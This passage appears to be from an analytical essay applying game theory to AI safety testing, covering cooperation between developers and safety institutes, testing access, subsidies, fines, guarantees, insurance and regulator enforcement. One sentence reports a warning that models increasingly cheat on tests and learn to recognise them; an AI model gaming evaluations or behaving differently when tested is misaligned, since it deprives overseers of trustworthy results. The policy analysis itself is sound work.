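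In the second row there is nothing to gain by letting the other side do the work, because half a test is worthless. The danger is paying for a half that the other side never completes. Each side should contribute only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do so, which makes staying out risk-dominant. (T and P are equal here, a borderline case of the stag hunt.)

In the third row, each side would rather run the test alone than leave the model untested. The pair's total payoff is 5 whether one side does all the work or they share it, so they disagree only about who does the work. That disagreement can still leave the model untested. In the mixed equilibrium, each side contributes with probability 40%, and 36% of the time neither does. If each side that contributed had to run the whole test, R would drop to 1. Each would then contribute only 25% of the time, and the model would go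 untested 56% of the time. Agreeing in advance who does which part is therefore useful even when either side could do everything.

In the first two rows, fear equals the cost of contributing minus the value of the first contribution, and greed equals that cost minus the value that the second contribution adds. In the first row both contributions are worth 2, so fear and greed are both 1. In the second row the first contribution is worth nothing and the second is worth 4, so fear is 3 and greed is −1. The same formulas work for chicken if the contributor's cost is 3 when it works alone and 1.5 when the two share the work.

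All this treats the two sides as equals. Suppose instead that the institute values every benefit twice as highly as the developer does. In the first row, it then ends up working alone, as in the earlier example of an institute that cares mainly about avoided harm. In the second row, the institute's enthusiasm is of less use. It will now take part if it thinks the developer is more than 37.5% likely to do so, but the developer still has to be 75% sure of the institute, and the institute cannot complete the test without the model. (Public money can change all three rows too, though not in the same way.)

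### Which tests fit which game

Neither developers nor institutes publish their payoffs, so matching these games to real tests is a matter of interpretation.

The stag hunt seems the best fit for tests that need both secret expertise, which the developer may lack, and an unreleased model without safeguards, which the institute lacks. Classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon are an example. Zero Energy fits less well because AISI plans to try it on other companies' models, so the five months would not have been wasted if OpenAI had withdrawn. An institute can also test a model with its safeguards on once the developer has released it. If these alternatives raise the institute's S from −3 to −1, it needs to be only 50% sure that the developer will cooperate, rather than 75%.

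The White House's request in September shows how easily an outsider can upset this kind of cooperation. In the second row, a developer gains only 1 by contributing when the institute does. If sharing a model with AISI also offended the US government, and that lowered the developer's payoff by more than 1, staying out would become its dominant choice. Building trust between the developer and AISI would not help, because the developer would stay out even if it were certain that AISI would contribute.

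The game of chicken describes routine tests that either side could run, such as a published set of hacking problems. Each side has reason to let the other pay for the staff and computing power. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. A developer in a game of chicken would ask for this so that the centre pays for the tests, but a developer in a stag hunt would also ask for it, because its own contribution is wasted if the centre has too few competent staff. We therefore can't infer from the request alone which game OpenAI thinks it is in.

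The prisoner's dilemma fits an open-ended search for faults, in which every extra week of work by either team turns up something new. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. If the developer's testers would have missed them, the two teams' contributions add up as in the first row. If both teams mostly find the same faults, the second team adds little and the game is closer to chicken. A developer and an institute could measure this overlap by having both teams search the same model separately and counting the faults that both find.

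### Short access and rising costs

In July 2026 people who test models complained about both sides of this bargain. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with capped use, which ruled out large or thorough tests. Bigger tests also needed more and more computing power. The testers the article names work or have worked for private evaluators rather than for AISI or the US centre, so it is not direct evidence about the public institutes, but the institutes also depend on voluntary access.

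The two-by-two tables don't show whether access lasts three weeks or three days. Suppose a week of testing benefits each side by 4 if both take part and by nothing if only one does, and a side gives up 3 for each week it puts in. If the developer offers three days, the institute should plan for three days, and if the institute has staff for only three days, the developer has no reason to offer more. Every length of test is therefore an equilibrium, including no test at all, although both sides would prefer the longest. Short tests could persist in this game just because each side expects them.

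A less charitable explanation is that the developer doesn't want a longer test. If a week's delay lowers its payoff by more than 4, it will prefer the shortest test that customers and governments accept, and reassurance from the institute won't change that. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, blamed short access on the arrangement being voluntary. Evaluators need companies' permission, he told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side". His explanation suggests conflicting interests rather than a failure to coordinate, though an evaluator is poorly placed to know how much a delay hurts the developer.

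Rising costs make cooperation harder in either case. In the stag hunt, the confidence each side needs that the other will contribute is the cost of contributing divided by the value of the finished test. If the cost rises from 3 to 3.6 and the value stays at 4, the confidence needed rises from 75% to 90%. Some of the increases are large. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test would require him to buy information about unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

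Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should take place during training, because a dangerous model can do harm before training ends. This could prevent accidents that a test just before release would be too late to stop. It would require the developer to give outsiders access to its unfinished work for much longer than a few days or weeks.

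### What a test adds to a promise

The benefit of a finished test, so far only a number in a table, comes partly from the faults that the developer can then repair and partly from trust. Suppose a hospital would buy a model if it knew that the developer had done its safety work properly, but the developer could secretly save £20 million by cutting corners. Without a test, the hospital has little reason to believe the developer's promise to do the work properly unless breaking it would cost the developer more than £20 million, for example through a contractual penalty or a lost reputation.

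Now suppose an institute can run a £1 million test that shows whether the developer has cut corners, and the hospital will not buy a model that fails. The developer does the safety work if it is certain the institute will test and the sale is worth more than the work costs. But if the institute is free to skip the test and save £1 million, the two are in an inspection game, and the developer will sometimes cut corners. The test therefore reliably prevents corner-cutting only if the institute can commit to running it.

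A commitment problem remains, but it is much smaller. The institute has to resist a temptation of £1 million, whereas the developer had to resist one of £20 million. One can judge a test by how much it lowers the total cost of reaching a good outcome, given the contracts, penalties and reputations that already exist. A test that looks weak by itself could be valuable if it makes a moderate penalty sufficient, while even an accurate test could be worth little if nobody will act on the result.

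A public institute with a fixed budget and permanent staff is well placed to make this commitment, since it saves little by leaving them idle. But it cannot commit to testing a model it may never receive, and a developer that had cut corners could refuse access. Customers might find a refusal suspicious if honest developers always agree to be tested. In September 2026, however, the White House's request gave OpenAI and Anthropic an innocent reason to withhold models from AISI, so an outsider could have learned little from a refusal.

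The developer also largely decides whether to act on the results. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards against dangerous cyber requests than the version AISI tested. That is a sensible precaution, but AISI could not have required it.

The developer also chooses how to train a model that it knows somebody will test. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, suspects that when every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training their models on it. The institute can protect its tests by keeping them secret. A routine test that either side could have run then requires both the institute's secret questions and the developer's model, so secrecy can turn chicken into a stag hunt. Secrecy doesn't solve every problem of accuracy, though. Chan also warned that models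 increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them, which would make a good result less reassuring even if the developer had been honest.

### More than two contributors

Some proposals would have many developers pay for safety work together. Young (2025) argues in *Who's Driving?* that shared safety investments become more valuable as more parties join, and that this makes it possible to design arrangements in which cooperation dominates defection.

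Cooperation is not necessarily a dominant strategy when each contribution adds more value than the last. Suppose that five developers can each contribute at a cost of 3, and that n contributions are worth n²/2 to every developer. The first contribution then adds 0.5, the second 1.5, the third 2.5, the fourth 3.5 and the fifth 4.5, so a developer gains by contributing only if at least three others already do. It is stable for all five to contribute, which gives each developer 9.5 after its own cost, but it is also stable for none to contribute. The game is a larger version of the stag hunt, in which the difficulty is getting the first three developers to contribute.

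Young's equations also show little growth in value. In the model, a developer that shares information adds to a common stock of knowledge, by an amount that does not depend on whether the others share. Every developer benefits in proportion to the stock, so the contributions mostly just add up. They reinforce each other only through a bonus for developers that share, which is also proportional to the stock but has a small suggested coefficient of 0.1. Young argues for the reinforcing effect by intuition, noting that a formal proof would be complex.

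A more basic difficulty is that sharing has no downside in this model and even speeds up the sharer's own progress. A developer would therefore share regardless of what its rivals did, and there would be no dilemma to solve. The choice to "cooperate" or "defect" is missing from Young's payoff formula and appears only in the sketch of a proof that cooperation can last, which assigns separate payoffs to cooperating, defecting and being punished. That sketch relies on a theorem for players who can observe one another perfectly, yet Young also assumes that an audit misses one defection in five. *Who's Driving?* is better read as a proposal for how developers might cooperate than as proof that they would.

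Whether shared testing becomes more valuable as more contributors join probably depends on what they share. If all developers use the same test, customers can compare the results, and each new participant makes the comparison more useful. Secret test questions become less useful as more companies see them, because each company could leak them or train on them. Research funding may well have diminishing returns, because the most promising projects usually get funded first.

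The AI Safety Fund is a pool of this last kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced it later that year to pay independent researchers for work such as developing new tests for dangerous capabilities. The fund started with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors, about as much as the US centre receives every year.

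If researchers publish their methods, a company can use them without paying, so the fund resembles the first row of the table. Suppose each of the four companies can pay 3 into the fund, and each contribution is worth 2 to every company. If all four pay, each gets 5, but a company that doesn't pay when the other three do gets 6. The members could remove this temptation by agreeing that nobody pays unless everybody does. A company that refused would then get 0 instead of 6, so it would do better to pay and get 5.

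The fund's existence is weak evidence that developers can overcome such a dilemma. A share of $10 million is a small sum for companies of this size, and each may have thought the research or the good publicity was worth the money regardless of what the others did. Companies also contribute only money to the fund, whereas joint testing with a public institute requires them to delay releases and let outsiders examine unreleased models.

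## Subsidies, fines and guarantees for testing

A government that wants more testing can change the payoffs. It can pay developers that test, fine those that don't, or promise to compensate a developer that tests when its rival doesn't. Changes in greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are enough to determine how each policy affects the game.

### How a subsidy changes the game

Suppose a government pays each developer an amount s for testing fully, whatever its rival does. R and S rise by s while T and P stay the same, so greed and fear both fall by s. If the developers start in a prisoner's dilemma, where both are positive, the result depends on the size of s:

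| Subsidy | Resulting game |
|---|---|
| below both greed and fear | prisoner's dilemma |
| above greed, below fear | stag hunt |
| above fear, below greed | chicken |
| above both | testing is dominant |

Suppose two developers have payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −3. Testing alone leaves a developer much worse off, so fear (P − S = 4) is larger than greed (T − R = 2). A subsidy of 3 for testing raises R to 6 and S to 0, which makes the order R > T > P > S, a stag hunt. Each developer will then test if it thinks the probability that the other will test is above (fear − s)/(fear − greed), where s is the subsidy and fear and greed are measured before it. This threshold is 75% for a subsidy of 2.5 and 50% for a subsidy of 3. Testing becomes risk-dominant once s exceeds 3, the average of greed and fear, and dominant once s exceeds 4.

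Two other developers have T = 6, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so their greed (3) is larger than their fear (1). A subsidy of 2 for testing raises R to 5 and S to 2, and the game becomes chicken. In the mixed equilibrium each developer tests half the time, so a quarter of the time neither does. The government could avoid that risk by subsidising only one of them. Cutting corners is still the unsubsidised developer's dominant choice. The subsidised developer can work this out, so it tests, because it gets 2 by testing alone and would get 1 if it also cut corners. It may resent that its rival gets 6.

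Paying the same subsidy of 3 to only one developer in the fearful pair gets neither to test. The unsubsidised developer cuts corners, and the subsidised one then does too, because it would get 1 from cutting corners and 0 from testing.

*From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns 2018) describes such changes as swaps in how players rank the four outcomes. If each player's two best outcomes change places, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, and chicken becomes a game in which cooperation is dominant. If the two worst change places, a prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken, and in a stag hunt cooperation becomes dominant. Bruns suggests that chicken may be easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because it needs one swap to make cooperation dominant instead of two. But the number of swaps is a poor guide to the size of the subsidy needed. In the joint tests of the previous section, a subsidy slightly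 above 1 makes both swaps in the prisoner's dilemma, while the stag hunt's single swap takes a subsidy of more than 3.

Developers can also need a larger subsidy to start testing than to continue. If both fearful developers are cutting corners, the government has to offer more than 4 to give either a reason to test alone. Once both are testing and each expects the other to continue, any subsidy above 2 will keep them testing. A government could therefore start with a large subsidy and reduce it later, as long as neither developer takes the reduction as a sign that the other is about to stop.

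The same thresholds apply to a deadlock. But in a deadlock, testing makes the two developers jointly worse off, not counting the subsidy, so subsidizing it makes sense only if testing protects other people.

### Fines, matching grants and guarantees

A fine for not testing lowers T and P by the amount of the fine. Greed and fear fall as much as they do with an equal subsidy, so the game is the same, but developers pay instead of the taxpayer. If everyone tests, nobody pays. A refundable deposit, which each developer pays in advance and gets back after testing, works the same way.

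*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes a similar comparison for ordinary errors in a supply chain. Fines raise safety spending but reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits but need public money. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, an effective fine leaves the developers better off. The fearful pair get 1 each without a fine, and 3 each if the threat of a fine makes both test. If developers oppose a fine that would apply equally to their rivals, they may be in a deadlock, or they may doubt that the government will enforce it evenly.

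A matching grant pays developers only if both test. It raises R alone, and so reduces greed but not fear. A guarantee pays a developer only if it tests alone, which raises S and reduces fear but not greed. For the fearful pair, a payment or fine of 5 gives these results:

| Policy | T | R | P | S | Game | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | −3 | prisoner's dilemma | 0 |
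| Flat subsidy | 5 | 8 | 1 | 2 | testing is dominant | 10 |
| Fine | 0 | 3 | −4 | −3 | testing is dominant | 0 |
| Matching grant | 5 | 8 | 1 | −3 | stag hunt | 10 if both test |
| Guarantee | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | chicken | 5 if only one tests |

A matching grant of any size leaves in place the equilibrium in which both developers cut corners. A developer that expects its rival to cut corners doesn't expect to receive the grant, so it still compares a payoff of 1 from cutting corners with −3 from testing. A large grant does make developers more willing to risk testing when they are unsure what their rival will do. Testing becomes risk-dominant when the grant exceeds greed plus fear, which is 6 here, twice the flat subsidy needed for the same effect.

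A guarantee larger than fear removes the bad equilibrium, because testing alone is then better than joining a rival in cutting corners. For this pair, greed is still positive, so only one developer tests and the government has to pay. In a stag hunt, greed is negative, so the guarantee makes testing the dominant strategy. Both developers test, and the government never has to pay as long as they believe it would.

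The cheapest way for a government to make testing dominant for the fearful pair through payments is to combine the last two policies. A matching grant slightly above 2 removes the greed, and a guarantee slightly above 4 removes the fear. Both developers then test, so the government pays only the grants, which total a little over 4. A flat subsidy with the same effect would cost a little over 8.

### Paying for joint tests

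The previous section described three ways a developer's and an institute's contributions to a test can combine. The totals below leave out subsidies and fines, which only transfer money.

In the prisoner's dilemma (T, R, P, S = 2, 1, 0, −1), greed and fear are both 1. A flat subsidy or fine above 1 makes both sides contribute and raises their total payoff from 0 to 2. A guarantee of the same size makes only one side contribute, for a total of 1.

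In the stag hunt (0, 1, 0, −3), a flat subsidy would have to exceed 3 for each side to make contributing dominant, so the government would spend more than 6 to produce a total benefit of 2. A guarantee above 3, paid only if the other side withdraws, has the same effect and costs nothing when both contribute. Only one side needs it. For example, a government could promise to reimburse an institute for a classified test if the developer withdraws. The institute would then prepare the test whatever it expected of the developer, and the developer, knowing this, would supply the model. (Bruns calls this kind of game Anticipation.) A badly written guarantee could cost a lot, because the institute might prepare carelessly and still claim the money. A guarantee would also fail if the developer had another reason to stay out, such as a request from its own government not to share the model. The institute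 would then work alone, and the guarantor would have to pay.

With the chicken payoffs (4, 2.5, 0, 1), there is little reason to subsidise both sides. A subsidy above 1.5 makes both contribute, but their total payoff, excluding the subsidy, is 5, the same as when one side does all the work. The subsidy helps only if they would otherwise fail to agree on who does the work and leave the model untested. Assigning the duty to one side prevents that just as well. If the institute gets the duty, a fee of 1.5 from the developer would leave each with 2.5, the same as if they had shared the work. If each contributor had to run the whole test, a subsidy that made both do so would reduce the total from 5 to 2.

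Assigning the duty to test becomes more useful when more companies could do the work. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which models safety in the pharmaceutical industry, justifies a subsidy with a volunteer's dilemma, in which one company's pioneering research benefits all of them. Suppose that a test costs whoever runs it 3 and is worth 4 to every company. In the mixed equilibrium, the test goes undone 56% of the time with two companies and 70% of the time with five, because each then has more others to rely on. A subsidy of 2 for the volunteer would reduce the figure for five companies to 18%. Assigning the test to one company in advance would reduce it to zero, if that company complied.

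The British and American institutes already subsidize testing by doing evaluations for free, but this does not compensate a developer for a delayed release. If free testing is worth 1 to each of the fearful developers, greed falls from 2 to 1 and fear from 4 to 3, and they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. Where delay is the main drawback of testing, a public institute may do more good by hiring enough people to finish its tests quickly.

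### What people do when the payoffs change

According to the rule above, a subsidy smaller than both greed and fear achieves nothing, because cutting corners is still the dominant strategy. However, *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,993 participants, many of whom cooperated even though they would have earned more by defecting.

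In one of the two main experiments, students and online workers each played eight prisoner's dilemmas without learning the results in between. The payoffs varied so that the researchers could separate the effects of temptation, fear and the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Cooperation rose with that gain and fell with temptation, but did not depend significantly on fear. In the other experiment, each online worker played only one of the eight games, and only the gain from mutual cooperation had a significant effect. An earlier meta-analysis by Mengel had found that fear mattered most, but it included games that were not strictly prisoner's dilemmas. When Gächter and colleagues removed those games, the effect of fear was no longer significant.

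A subsidy or fine that is too small to change the game could still lead to more testing, because it widens the gap between R and P. A guarantee that is too small doesn't change this gap and may well have no effect. The experiments are less informative about a guarantee large enough to remove fear entirely, because defection remained dominant in all the games. The participants were also deciding on their own behalf, for small sums, whereas a company's managers have to justify their choices to its owners.

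### Rivals that reward and punish each other

The incentives could also come from other developers. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han and colleagues add two kinds of careful developer to their race model. A punisher slows down a rival that has just ignored safety, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a rival that has just been careful, for example by lending it staff. Both lose some of their own speed by doing this.

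Without incentives, when unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, risk-taking spreads against the developers' joint interest if the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. A sanction that stops both the punisher and its target makes punishing risk-dominant against risk-taking throughout this range. In a race of 100 rounds, a sanction that lowers both speeds by 0.75 does so only when the risk is above about 67%. Rewards help only if they speed up the receiver by more than they slow the giver. If a reward adds 3 to the receiver's speed and takes 1.5 off the giver's, rewarding is risk-dominant against risk-taking when the risk is above 44%.

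Neither rewarders nor punishers take over completely. A careful developer that accepts rewards without giving any does better than a rewarder, so rewarders stay rare. They still make it easier for careful development to spread. When everyone is careful, punishers do no better than other careful developers, so their numbers can drift down, and then risk-taking returns.

In terms of the four payoffs, a reward from a rival resembles a matching grant, because a developer receives it only if both are careful. A punishment mainly lowers T, because it hurts a risk-taker that meets a careful punisher, but two risk-takers don't punish each other. A careful developer surrounded by risk-takers therefore usually still loses the race, and universal risk-taking remains an equilibrium. This changes if the punishment slows the target a lot and sets the punisher back only a little. The punisher then overtakes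 the risk-taker and wins, so a developer no longer loses by being the only careful one.

Punishment this effective also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is below 33%, even though developers would earn more by taking it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and find that rewards do not cause it. They recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments when it is clearly dangerous. But their model leaves out harm to the public. Including that harm could justify some punishments they count as over-regulation, and could mean that rewards are too weak where developers still take risks.

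### Money that developers can spend on speed

A subsidy for testing changes greed and fear because only developers who test receive it. A grant with no conditions raises all four payoffs by the same amount, so it changes neither. Such a grant may make things worse if a developer can use the money to get ahead, since that raises T.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study a subsidy that developers can divert in this way. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning a prize, and more safety work lowers the chance of a disaster, which would cancel the prize and harm every developer. Safety also gets harder as performance improves, and θ measures how much harder. If a developer multiplies all its computing power by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor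 of c^(α − θβ), where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power. With α = β = 0.5, doubling computing power improves the odds by 19% if θ is 0.5, and worsens them by 29% if θ is 2.

For identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore increases safety only if θ is below α/β. Above that value, a government that wanted more safety would do better to tax computing power than to subsidise it. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, so the model mainly shows what a government would need to know before choosing between the two.

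The results are different when the government subsidises only one developer. As that developer's price of computing power approaches zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%, because its rivals become practically unable to compete and it can shift its effort from performance to safety. Unless θ is fairly low, however, a small subsidy reduces safety, which recovers only when the developer's price is very low.

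Jensen and colleagues also ask which developer to subsidise when one gets more performance out of the same computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the more productive developer unless θ is below −1, meaning that better performance makes safety much easier. If every developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the less productive one when θ is low and the more productive one when θ is high. When θ is very high, no subsidy is better than any of the moderate subsidies they compare.

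Helping the more safety-conscious developer can backfire. It works reliably only if the rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve and if only the winner can cause a disaster. When the developers differ instead in how much they would lose from a disaster, subsidising the less worried one is often better. A comfortable lead gives that developer less reason to cut corners, and its more worried rival would have cut few anyway. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameters and kept the claims that held in all of them, so these results are not proven.

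In this model, subsidising one company improves safety by entrenching it, because the other developers can't keep up. Entrenchment is also the usual objection to such subsidies, and the model leaves out its drawbacks. The prize is fixed, so no customers pay monopoly prices, and no new companies can enter and restart the race. A government that had paid for one developer's lead might also be reluctant to publish a test that the developer had failed. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheap computing power in return for a set level of safety. If open to every developer, such a contract would amount to a flat subsidy for testing and would not need to create a monopoly.

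Even a conditional subsidy could indirectly pay for faster development. A developer that would have tested anyway can spend the money it saves on making its models more capable, and one whose models have become safer may choose to go faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how large the second effect might be. In the starting scenario, three developers use 5% of their computing power for safety and 50% for making their models more capable, and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they are required to use 25% for safety, they raise the share for capability to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6%. In a separate calculation, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the probability to 63% if the developers kept the same pace, but they speed up and it ends at 66%.

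So the developers offset about a quarter of that improvement, which is a reason to expect less from safety spending but not to abandon it. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, and the 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario. The model may also exaggerate the response, because its developers earn nothing from current customers and so lose no income when they move computing power from customers to research. With 25% of computing power going to safety and 75% to research, they would have stopped serving customers.

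### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can work like a fine that rises with the risk. Suppose an accident would do £100 billion of damage, but the developer is worth only £20 billion and can't lose more than that. Testing costs £200 million and halves the probability of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. This reduces the expected damage by £500 million but the developer's own expected loss by only £100 million, so the developer doesn't test. Now suppose the law requires it to insure against the full damage, and the insurer charges exactly the expected cost. The premium is £1 billion without testing and £500 million with it. The developer saves £500 million by spending £200 million, so it tests.

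This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has tested. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer has no reason to test, since someone else will pay for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers try to limit it by leaving part of the loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's safety measures, adjusting the premium to the risk and refusing cover to careless companies. Insurance makes an industry safer when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and funded research, while others have underpriced cover to win customers, or have encouraged companies to treat safety rules as a formality and hide information.

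Trout argues that advanced AI needs a narrow form of compulsory insurance, in which one specialised insurer covers a few large developers against catastrophes. Ideally this insurer would be a mutual, which its customers own. A single insurer would not have to underprice the risk to keep its customers. It could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because the others would benefit too. In a mutual, an accident at one company costs all the others money, so each has a reason to care how well its rivals test. Trout would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover, because the money would never leave the company.

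Under the proposal, the insurer would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. An error in that estimate matters less if it affects tested and untested models equally, because a developer's decision to test depends on the difference between the two premiums. But the insurer would still need to know how much a test reduces the risk, and there is little evidence about that either. Developers running a mutual might also agree on tests that are convenient for all of them. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, though the company did not fund the research.

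### Choosing an amount without knowing the payoffs

All these policies seem to require the regulator to know the developers' greed and fear. Asking the developers is not much help, since those hoping for a subsidy have a reason to exaggerate the cost of testing. Han and colleagues argue in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that incentives are harder to set correctly in an AI race than in a prisoner's dilemma, because the regulator first has to know whether the race is a dilemma.

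The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han can show how much this matters. For players who are either always safe or always unsafe, the payoffs given earlier imply the following greed and fear over the whole race:

| Maximum risk | Greed | Fear | Subsidy that makes safety dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.4 | 55.8 | more than 55.8 |
| 60% | −10.4 | 21.8 | more than 21.8 |
| 90% | −46.8 | 1.4 | more than 1.4 |

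The lower the risk, the larger the subsidy has to be. A regulator would have to offer each player 56 points to be certain of success. At a maximum risk of 10%, it would spend 112 points and leave the players jointly about 4 points worse off. A fine of 56 points would avoid the public spending but leave the players with the same loss.

A guarantee avoids this mistake. Suppose the regulator promises 25 points to any player that is safe while its rival is unsafe. At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, the promise makes safety dominant, so both players are safe and nobody claims the money. At 10% a lone safe player would get about 30 points, still much less than the 61 it expects if both are unsafe. Both therefore stay unsafe, and again nobody claims. The regulator does not need to know which of the three games it is dealing with. (For risks between about 13% and 55%, however, mutual safety would be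 better for both players and this guarantee is too small to bring it about.)

Han and colleagues favour a different policy that also uses what the developers know. Developers can choose to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and the regulator punishes only those that sign and then break it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer has nothing to lose by signing an agreement that takes effect only if its rival signs too. If the penalty is large enough, both keep to the agreement and gain from it. In a deadlock they don't sign, and the regulator doesn't force them to run tests that would make them worse off. This policy is sensible if the developers themselves would suffer most of the harm. If most of it would fall on other people, the developers may refuse to sign exactly when the public most needs the tests, and a guarantee has the same weakness. In that case, a fine or subsidy based on even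 a rough estimate of the harm to the public would be better.

The regulator has to find out whether a developer has tested, whichever policy it chooses. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* gives a formula for a company that regulators inspect with probability y. Complying costs the company C, plus k³ in red tape if it is inspected, and only an inspection can lead to a subsidy or a fine. The company gains by complying if y × (subsidy + fine − k³) is greater than C. If C is 1 and the red tape costs 0.5, the subsidy and fine together have to exceed 1.5 when inspection is certain, and 4.5 when the probability of inspection is 0.25.

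## A regulator that may choose not to inspect

The formula at the end of the previous section takes the probability of an inspection as given. But regulators decide how often to inspect, and inspections take money and staff time. If nearly every developer complies, a regulator may conclude that checking is a waste of money, and developers that expect this have less reason to comply.

### Users, developers and regulators

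Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model the regulator as a player alongside a developer and a user. The user either adopts the developer's AI system or does without it. The developer either complies with the safety rules or violates them to save time and money. The regulator either enforces the rules or saves the cost of doing so. The payoffs depend on these quantities:

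- u: what a user gains from a safe system. An unsafe one is worth e × u, where e is at most 1, and is negative if the system does the user more harm than good.
- m: the developer's revenue from a sale
- c: the developer's cost of complying
- f: the fine for a violation
- b: the funding a regulator receives if the user adopts the system
- k: the regulator's cost of enforcing the rules
- v: the regulator's extra cost of punishing a violator

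| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adopts | complies | enforces | u | m − c | b − k |
| adopts | complies | does not | u | m − c | b |
| adopts | violates | enforces | e × u | m − f | b − k − v |
| adopts | violates | does not | e × u | m | b |
| refuses | complies | enforces | 0 | −c | −k |
| refuses | complies | does not | 0 | −c | 0 |
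| refuses | violates | enforces | 0 | 0 | −k |
| refuses | violates | does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Complying always costs the developer c, and it avoids a fine f only if the user adopts the system and the regulator enforces the rules. If a share x of users adopt and a share z of regulators enforce, a violator expects to pay f × x × z, so a developer complies if f × x × z is greater than c. If complying costs 1, a fine of 3 deters violations only when x × z is more than one third. If half the users adopt and half the regulators enforce, the expected fine is 0.75, so the developer does better by violating the rules.

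Enforcing always leaves the regulator worse off, because it costs k, or k + v if there is a violator to punish, and brings in nothing. The fine does not appear in the regulator's payoffs, so even a very large fine would not change this. Developers then have no reason to comply. Users adopt the unsafe system if e is positive and refuse it if e is negative.

This bleak result depends heavily on two assumptions. The regulator does not care whether users are harmed, and enforcement would not protect them, since the user of an unsafe system gets e × u whether or not the developer pays a fine. A regulator that could block an unsafe product and cared enough about the harm would have a reason to enforce. Alalawi and colleagues have in mind governments that delegate enforcement to others, such as private audit firms, which may care mostly about their own profits.

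### A reward for catching violators

The first remedy Alalawi and colleagues study is a reward for regulators that catch violators. Let n be the reward minus v, the cost of punishing. If a share y of developers comply, a regulator that enforces can expect x × (1 − y) × n, and it will enforce if this is more than k.

Suppose that all users adopt, complying costs a developer 1, the fine is 3, enforcing costs a regulator 1 and the net reward is 4. Developers and regulators then play an inspection game, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Developers are indifferent when 3z = 1, so a third of regulators enforce. Regulators are indifferent when 4(1 − y) = 1, so three quarters of developers comply.

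Changing one number at a time gives these equilibria:

| Change | Regulators that enforce | Developers that comply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Fine rises from 3 to 6 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| Cost of complying falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| Net reward rises from 4 to 8 | 1/3 | 7/8 |
| Cost of enforcing falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 | 7/8 |
| Inspections catch only half of violators | 2/3 | 1/2 |

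Doubling the fine halves enforcement and leaves compliance unchanged. At first, more developers comply, because a one-third chance of a fine of 6 is worse than a certain compliance cost of 1. But once fewer than a quarter of developers violate the rules, enforcement is no longer worth its cost, and regulators cut back. They stop cutting back when only a sixth of them enforce and a quarter of developers again violate the rules.

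*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) traces this paradox of penalties to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who used it to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent's choices as a fixed risk. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for the general pattern, in which each side's incentives affect only what the other side does. In the table, therefore, paying regulators more or making enforcement cheaper for them raises compliance, but a larger fine does not.

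The last row of the table follows *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) in allowing for inspections that miss some violations. If inspections catch only half of violators, twice as many developers violate the rules, even though twice as many regulators enforce them. A government that already has a large fine may therefore achieve more by paying for better tests than by raising the fine.

A larger fine still saves money, because it achieves the same compliance with half as much enforcement. It would also raise compliance if regulators kept the fines as their reward. If they had no other reward and punishing cost them nothing extra, a fine of 3 would leave a third of developers violating the rules, and a fine of 6 would leave a sixth.

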